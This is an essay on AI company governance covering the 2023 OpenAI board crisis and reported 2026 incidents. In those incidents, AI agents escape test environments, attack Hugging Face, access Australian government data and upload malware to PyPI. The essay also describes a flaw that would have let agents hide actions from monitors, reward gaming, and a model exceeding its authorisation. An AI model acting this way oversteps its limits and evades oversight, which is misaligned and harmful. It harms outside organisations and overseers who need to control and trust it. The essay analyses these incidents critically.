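On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. Even a verdict on the substance would have concerned OpenAI's alleged promises to Musk, so the trial's useful evidence on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman comes from the testimony rather than the verdict.

### Coup, defeated check or unprepared board

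There are three common explanations of what went wrong in November 2023. The first is that a faction tried to seize the company. The second is that the board used a proper check on its chief executive, which staff and investors then defeated. The third is that the directors failed to prepare for the dismissal or explain it.

| Fact | A faction's coup | A proper check, defeated by staff and investors | An unprepared board |
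| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutskever waited for a favourable majority | Explained | Partly explained | Not explained |
| The independent directors asked for evidence about Altman's honesty | Partly explained | Explained | Not explained |
| They made no full inquiry and did not hear Altman's side | Partly explained | Not explained | Explained |
| They gave staff no examples of his dishonesty | Not explained | Not explained | Explained |
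| Murati and Sutskever changed sides within days | Not explained | Partly explained | Partly explained |
| The board gave in after the staff letter and Microsoft's offer | Not explained | Explained | Partly explained |

Those who suspect a coup often point to the directors' outside connections. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a forum post from the day of the dismissal, noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the dangers of AI seriously. OpenAI's lawyer suggested something similar when questioning Sutskever. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation formerly run by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The merger talks make this connection look more suspicious.

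The four directors who removed Altman did not behave much like a faction with a shared aim. Weeks earlier one of them had supported removing another, and they disagreed about the merger. None of them took Altman's job, and by Monday Sutskever had switched sides. WilmerHale's finding that they did not act over safety or the pace of development also makes an effective altruist plot less likely. Altman's alleged campaign against Toner fits the definition of factional pressure at least as well as the directors' conduct does. If he had replaced her with an ally, his opponents would have had only three of the six votes, which may explain some of their haste.

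The best explanation of why the directors acted and then gave in is that staff and investors defeated a proper check on the chief executive. A nonprofit board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it has a good reason to replace him. But OpenAI needed its researchers and Microsoft's money and computers. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not make the researchers or Microsoft work with the person they chose.

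The staff letter is poor evidence that the directors were wrong about Altman, because most of its signatories had not seen the directors' evidence. That was largely the directors' fault. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" was a reason to keep the plan from him before the vote, but not to withhold examples from everyone afterwards. *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* argues that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to consult lawyers, take statements from the executives who had complained and draft a proper explanation.

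The directors were also overconfident about how people would react. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Interviewing a few of the colleagues named in his memo would have tested the allegations and probably given the board some idea of how loyal the staff were to Altman.

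The most plausible account is that the board had a legitimate power to check Altman but used it badly. The directors had a serious reason to act, but the dismissal was itself an overreach because they had not secured Murati's support, prepared staff or found out what Microsoft would do. Better preparation might have kept Murati on their side and given employees a reason to wait before signing. It would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the money at stake in the share sale, so Altman might still have returned.

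Whether leaving Altman in place would have been a worse mistake depends partly on allegations that are still disputed. In November 2026 Toner said on the Decoder podcast that she would "of course" vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). But she also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and more people involved in the decisions.

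Sutskever testified that, with few exceptions, the person who controls AGI will probably be someone very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be much like choosing between politicians. If he is right, replacing Altman with someone more candid would have only partly solved the problem, because any successor would still have controlled much of what the board heard, and the directors would have needed their own ways to check it.

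## OpenAI's decisions under pressure in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could not rely on what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them. By the summer of 2026 the company had a more basic problem, because nobody there, including Altman, knew everything its AI agents were doing. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Between July and November, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked another company. In the same months it paused training twice, released its most capable model, withheld the next one and faced a lawsuit from California.

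### The July attack and the August pause

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast.

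METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. OpenAI says no human directed them.

A week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of who was behind it. If OpenAI's account is right, no executive or committee chose to let the attack continue, because none knew about it. The decisions that matter came earlier, when somebody at OpenAI approved a test of dangerous models without enough monitoring to notice an attack lasting more than two days, and later, when the company's leaders had to decide how much work to stop. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman said he grasped the scale of the incident from a message from a security team member who had seen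 nothing like it in their career.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

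In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, Brockman said the company also moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. Altman called this OpenAI's first "security sprint". Moving that many engineers off products is a considerable commitment, and harder to dismiss as public relations than a promise to improve.

Outside pressure was growing at the same time. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General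 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI's leaders may have paused training because they judged it unsafe, because they expected investigators to ask why they had not, or for both reasons.

### Astra's release and the September pause

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the critical level for hacking ability. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, with wider access to follow. *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Brockman was expected to announce wider access to the company's security tools that same day. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. The Safety and Security Committee must at least have decided not to use its veto. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado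 investigador crítico de la IA*.

The release came less than two months after the July attack and six days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which makes it look hasty. But OpenAI restricted what the public could do with the model. The attack also happened during a test in which OpenAI had removed safeguards it normally adds before release, so it was only indirect evidence of how the released version would behave. Whether the release was an overreach depends on what the committee knew about those safeguards on 3 September and how much doubt remained.

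Another agent gained limited access to the internet during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended training, testing and internal use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to summer incidents involving US government sites. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after 11 days, according to a company statement reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

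The September incident came 23 days after the large run restarted, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated how well its August repairs would work. Before restarting again, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. This was a better test than waiting to see whether anything went wrong, but OpenAI ran it and decided for itself that the results were good enough.

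Outsiders were less certain about the repairs. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. The review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

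In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Unlike with the pauses, OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and withheld the model before any customer could use it.

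Reports of both pauses and the shelved release mostly attribute the decisions to "OpenAI", so it is unclear whether Kolter's committee forced management to stop, OpenAI's safety framework required it, or Altman and his colleagues chose to. The immediate result is the same for people a dangerous model might harm, but if managers chose to stop, that shows only that they were cautious on that occasion. It gives no assurance that the committee or the framework would stop them if they wanted to go ahead.

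### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI was slow to tell Australia's government that its models had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's account of California's lawsuit, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the public heard about an Australian intrusion only in the admissions that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

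OpenAI and other developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Any such delay includes the time taken to notice the intrusion and the time between noticing it and telling anyone. If OpenAI found the Australian access only when it reviewed old records after July, the main failure was in monitoring. If its staff already knew in June, somebody decided to withhold information that a foreign government needed to protect health records. OpenAI would also have had a warning, before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents could reach other people's systems. That would make it more like NASA before Challenger, which kept flying shuttles although its engineers knew about the damaged seals.

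OpenAI adopted a new disclosure policy on 16 September, promising to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain". The first incident to test the policy occurred on 20 September, and OpenAI reported it by 25 September. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those notices must have come long after the activity, because OpenAI was still reviewing its models' actions going back to before the July attack.

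### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and is responsible for overseeing safety. This was the first state lawsuit over the agents' attacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

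The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count alone doesn't show how often control failed, because that depends on the number of test sessions. Eighty failures would be 8% of a thousand sessions but a tiny fraction of ten million. Even a tiny failure rate could be unacceptable if a single failure can damage a hospital's computers. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

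Bonta claims more broadly that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He says the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

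It matters which of those two words is right. If managers saw the signs and kept to the schedule, they were putting speed ahead of safety, as Bonta says. If they missed the signs, they may have sincerely believed that their monitoring worked, which would point to overconfidence. Internal messages showing who raised a warning and who answered it would help settle the question.

Two days after the state sued, Brockman made remarks that gave its case some support. Appearing with Altman at the DealBook Summit in New York, he said models had become so capable that developers had to think about safety, security and alignment, according to Infobae. He described this as new and a big cultural change, though he was speaking about the whole industry. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would have given it plenty of time to prepare.

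California can win without proving anything about OpenAI's culture. One of its two legal claims is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing were fraudulent under this law, the state must persuade the court that they were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone intended to deceive. The exact wording of those assurances will matter, because a judge may find a statement such as "we monitor our models closely" too vague to call false.

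The other claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. Courts traditionally apply this to problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. California has to show that unsafe testing caused such an interference, and that the harm outweighs the social value of testing models this way. OpenAI could reply that developers use tests of hacking ability to discover which models are too dangerous to release. That is a good argument for running such tests, but a weaker one for running them where agents can reach the internet unnoticed.

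The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be much higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring it to test its models safely. The order would probably matter most, because OpenAI's leaders could not waive it when a deadline approached.

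OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California was singling the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other developers have had similar incidents, which weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture was uniquely bad but does not show that its testing was safe.

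Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. He defended "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models gradually because some risks appear only in real use. Brockman added that building a system in isolation and switching it on only when it was finished would be far more frightening. They may be right about releases, but their argument barely addresses the lawsuit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the real world.

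The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. Both accounts could be partly true, since the company could tell investigators how many incidents it had counted but refuse to hand over the details.

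OpenAI has publicly called the July attack "unprecedented" and a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is consistent with the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a company can foresee the first event of its kind if it knows about the hazards that could cause it.

### Staff and the second $25 million

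Before the July attack, OpenAI's staff had changed the mind of Brockman, one of its most powerful executives, in a dispute over Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give the same again in 2026.

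Staff feared that the committee was fighting AI regulation in OpenAI's name. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, to clarify the company's relationship with the committee, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group represented its views. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the statement before it was published.

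Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the committee had become such a distraction for people at OpenAI. He never announced the decision publicly, and it became widely known only at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Brockman's message supports the view that staff pressure affected him, but he may already have been hesitating. The committee had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March, and it missed that deadline well before the meeting with Lehane. In a May interview, Brockman also said he disagreed with some of the committee's spending. However, the donation could have been late for another reason, such as a delay in arranging the payment, and some staff may have complained to him earlier. Most likely,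 Brockman had his own doubts, and staff pushed him into a decision he might otherwise have kept postponing.

The staff who objected were a faction that acted as a check, although no rule let them stop the donation. Brockman needed their goodwill, and they could all see that he was embarrassing the company. In 2023, most of the same workforce had used similar leverage to undo the board's attempt to check Altman.

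What they achieved was limited. Leading the Future still had $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm. In July OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000, less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, for a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance. Staff influence over company policy may have mattered more. After employees objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability, the company withdrew its support and backed a much stronger bill.

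It is also unclear how independent of OpenAI the committee was. Lehane gave advice when it was set up, and Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he chose one of its two leaders. The head of an affiliated group described OpenAI as one of its four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave money, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current role. If the denials are accurate, staff changed how an executive spent his own money. If OpenAI had more influence than it admits, staff also helped change a political strategy that its leaders had never openly presented to them.

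### The dispute over cybersecurity and Christiano's appointment

In November another disagreement emerged, over what OpenAI should sell. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* describes how Brockman pushed to make cybersecurity a larger part of the business, which led to a confrontation over safety. In August Brockman had told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that she would be leaving the company after only eight months in the job. By late November OpenAI hoped to earn more from cybersecurity than from coding tools, though its plan was still "blurry", according to The Information's *OpenAI's Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*.

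OpenAI's product announcements show the same ambition. On 5 November it gave approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find software weaknesses. A week later Brockman told a conference that companies would be only as well protected as the AI model they used, according to BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026). The same day, campaign groups sued in San Francisco to limit the development of more powerful models.

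Brockman's strategy has a reasonable basis, because if criminals will soon have models that can break into computer systems, defenders need equally good models to find the weaknesses first. But the hacking ability that led to Astra's critical rating is also what OpenAI wants to sell, so each restriction on it could now reduce the revenue of a business that Brockman is promoting. Sales and safety staff are therefore likely to disagree about those restrictions, as Allison's model of bargaining among officials would predict.

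Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release began. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), and had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. Cadena 3 reports that he agreed to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and model evaluations in his continuing work for the US government.

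In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he joined. He writes that AI systems might soon be able to do all AI research themselves, so each generation could quickly build a better one. He doubts that anyone could control the resulting systems with current methods, because developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can, and some agents may learn to seek power or hide misconduct to get it. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

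Christiano puts the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these are rough personal beliefs. Taken literally, they imply that the risk will rise from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the following two, if the first year passes safely (1 − √(0.85 ÷ 0.96)).

Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing down when necessary. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Bonta's complaint quotes his warning about loss of control as the view of current and former OpenAI employees, but omits his view that the whole industry was failing.

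An expert who thinks the danger is this serious is less likely than most directors to approve a risky model out of politeness. He should also notice more easily when a technical briefing leaves something out. But he has only one vote on the committee and none on the company's board. Neither he nor Kolter can object to a test they have not heard about, so his appointment will matter most if they have their own sources of information.

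### Late checks or costly ones

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports the criticism that it stopped only after its agents had harmed somebody. It also supports the defence that the company held back a model and halted training while its competitors carried on.

| Decision | What prompted it | Harm to outsiders first? | What OpenAI gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Two weeks of some training, and an early start to its largest run |
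| September pause | An agent's access to the internet on 20 September | Not from that incident, according to OpenAI | 11 days of training and internal use |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | None reported from this model | The planned October release |

The critics are right about August. OpenAI had good reason to know that its models were dangerous, but it tightened its controls only after the attack on an outside company. Its safeguards failed again within weeks. By the time Christiano joined, investigators in several states were asking questions.

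The best evidence for OpenAI's defenders is that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, without waiting for someone to be hurt. It also paused in September after what seems to have been a near miss. Unlike NASA before Challenger, OpenAI stopped, looked for further weaknesses and found some. A company that cared only about growth probably would not have shelved the model or paused.

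OpenAI's sacrifices were limited. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and the September pause covered training and internal use, so customers could presumably keep using Astra. OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap. That may turn out to be its most expensive decision, but OpenAI was facing several state investigations, which would have given it other reasons to wait.

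These decisions suggest that OpenAI became more willing to pause during the year, but they are weaker evidence that anyone there can force its leaders to do so. The clearest case of people changing a leader's plans against his apparent wishes remains the second $25 million, where the pressure came from employees with no formal authority. If California's lawsuit reaches discovery, the committee's minutes could show whether it ordered either pause or learned of them after management had decided.

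## Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compared

OpenAI's troubles may come from its unusual structure and the distrust among its leaders, or from pressures that every frontier developer faces. Comparing it with developers that have different structures can help separate these explanations. If a company with an independent trust, a unit of a large conglomerate and a company under one man's control all make the same kind of decision, internal structure explains less of it. A useful comparison covers who pressed for each strategic decision, who objected, what check applied and what followed.

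### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy promised, for example, that if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and would pause training and release if it could not put them in place in time.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations. It no longer promises to pause if it cannot meet them.

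Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. It also wrote that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

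Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite and had advocated it for about a year. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against the change but not veto it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but then warmed to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could have forced a pause. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its promises than to retain one it would break. But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other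 developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would answer that a unilateral pause does the least good in that situation.

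The rewrite also added a requirement that both the board and the Trust approve Anthropic's risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway. For other risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the Trust.

Given what Anthropic knew at the time, its 2023 pledge looks more like overreach than the withdrawal does. The company had committed to future safeguards that it had mostly not defined and might not be able to build. A footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and a 2024 revision extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people still thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic's leaders had cited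 the pledge as evidence that the company would resist commercial pressure, according to a TIME report quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

The same article's headline links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, which was in dispute with Anthropic that month. The timing suggests a connection, but Karnofsky had wanted the change long before then, and the rewrite did not remove the limits on Claude's use that the department opposed.

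Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times in less than five months, according to the change log in version 3.4 (2026). Frequent revisions may keep a safety framework accurate, but they also make it harder for staff or outsiders to hold the company to any particular version.

### Claude's break-ins and Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched its records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All three happened during hacking tests built by the same outside company, which had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it.

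Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the suspended training.

Anthropic had shown restraint earlier in the year, before it knew of any break-in. In February it discarded three days of training after the model learned to game its rewards. By spring its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could vet them, so in April the company froze changes to those tasks for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy around the time it announced that it would not release its Mythos model to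 the public.

This effort did not cover the tests run by outside companies, where the break-ins occurred. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records from those tests afterwards. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, but the company discovered this only in August, while collecting records for METR to investigate.

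Anthropic's first explanation was overconfident and too favourable to its models, though the company later corrected it publicly. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

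Anthropic and OpenAI have different structures but reacted in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies partly blamed their training environments and built similar monitoring tools. Anthropic already had OpenAI's disclosure to draw on, so its response was not independent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as it followed its safeguards. The pauses show that the company could still stop some work after dropping its pledge. At both companies, it is unclear whether a director or committee could have stopped work that managers wanted to continue.

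### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the danger, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, so they believed they had to get there first. If he is right, a better-informed staff and an independent trust were not enough to keep Anthropic out of the race.

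Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of his shares. He therefore gave up money to speak, but had little time to see how the company made decisions. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. He is a useful witness to what his colleagues feared, but he did not identify a reckless decision.

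Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for controlling superintelligence. He stayed at the company, choosing what Hirschman called voice, whereas Coxon had chosen exit. It is a good sign that a senior employee could write this under his own name, but neither man had the power to slow the company down.

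### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a disappointing reception. The company had entered a specially tuned, unreleased version in a public chatbot ranking. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had fudged some of its test results and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Zuckerberg reacted quickly. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its older AI teams, and LeCun left to start his own company.

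Critics of founder control could call Zuckerberg's response an expensive overreaction to one bad release, while supporters could reply that he recognised a failure and acted within weeks, when a divided leadership might have protected the old teams for another year. Meta could afford the expense, so the money alone does not establish overreach, but no one who disagreed could have made him wait.

The new group produced a family of models called Muse. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. His example shows that a founder with full control can choose caution, but outsiders can infer little from it about what he would do if a longer delay threatened to leave Meta far behind.

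### xAI and the departure of its founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people. By mid-February 2026, shortly after he merged the company into SpaceX, at least six of the eleven had left. Musk said a reorganisation intended to speed up the work had required parting with some people.

The departures probably weakened informal restraint on Musk at xAI, because a co-founder finds it easier than a recent recruit to tell him that he is wrong. The company had few formal checks to lose, since Musk controlled both companies in the merger. The departures do not prove that the founders objected to his decisions. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, left in 2025 to start a firm that would invest in AI safety research, and others may have wanted a rest or a company of their own.

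The release of Grok 4 is better evidence of how xAI weighs speed against caution. On 8 July 2025 the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, which xAI blamed on a faulty update. xAI did not postpone the launch of Grok 4. It released the model the next day without publishing a safety report, though it may have done some testing privately. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the lack of a report, and xAI published a short one about six weeks later.

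### Google's merger of its AI groups

Google had two leading AI groups for years, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. DeepMind's founders had been negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. ChatGPT's success then alarmed Google's management, and in April 2023 Sundar Pichai merged the groups under Demis Hassabis to make faster progress. The merged group released the first Gemini model that December.

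Competition clearly influenced the timing of Google's merger. Google's internal structure allowed Pichai to combine the groups without an outside trust's consent. The merger also ended a rivalry between two factions that had competed for the same computers, so it may have improved decisions as well as speeding them up.

Google has been slow to publish safety information when it is bad or incomplete. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a safety report, and in 2026 it was late to confirm an incident during a test of a Gemini model. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, was also slow to tell Australia about its agents' intrusion. Managers at any of these companies have reason to fear bad publicity, regardless of who elects the board.

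### Whether competition explains the decisions

| Decision | Who pressed for it | Who objected | What check applied | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Karnofsky and the executives | Outside critics | Board approval, with advice from the Trust | Four further revisions by July |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, 2026 | Unclear | Nobody in public | Unclear | Most work resumed within weeks |
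| Meta rebuilds its AI group, 2025 | Zuckerberg | LeCun, at least afterwards | None that could overrule Zuckerberg | The Muse models |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Unclear | Nobody in public | Zuckerberg's own judgement | He cited it against a general slowdown |
| xAI launches Grok 4, 2025 | Musk | Researchers at rival companies | None that could overrule Musk | A safety report six weeks later |
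| Google merges its AI groups, 2023 | Pichai | DeepMind's founders had earlier sought independence | Alphabet's management | Gemini within eight months |

The rival explanation for overreach is that competition forces companies to take risks whatever their structure. Suppose two developers can each pause or continue. If both pause, each gains 6. If both continue, each gains 2, because an accident becomes more likely. If one continues alone, it gains 8 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if they had both paused. A board with perfect information, no factions and no overconfidence would still vote to continue.

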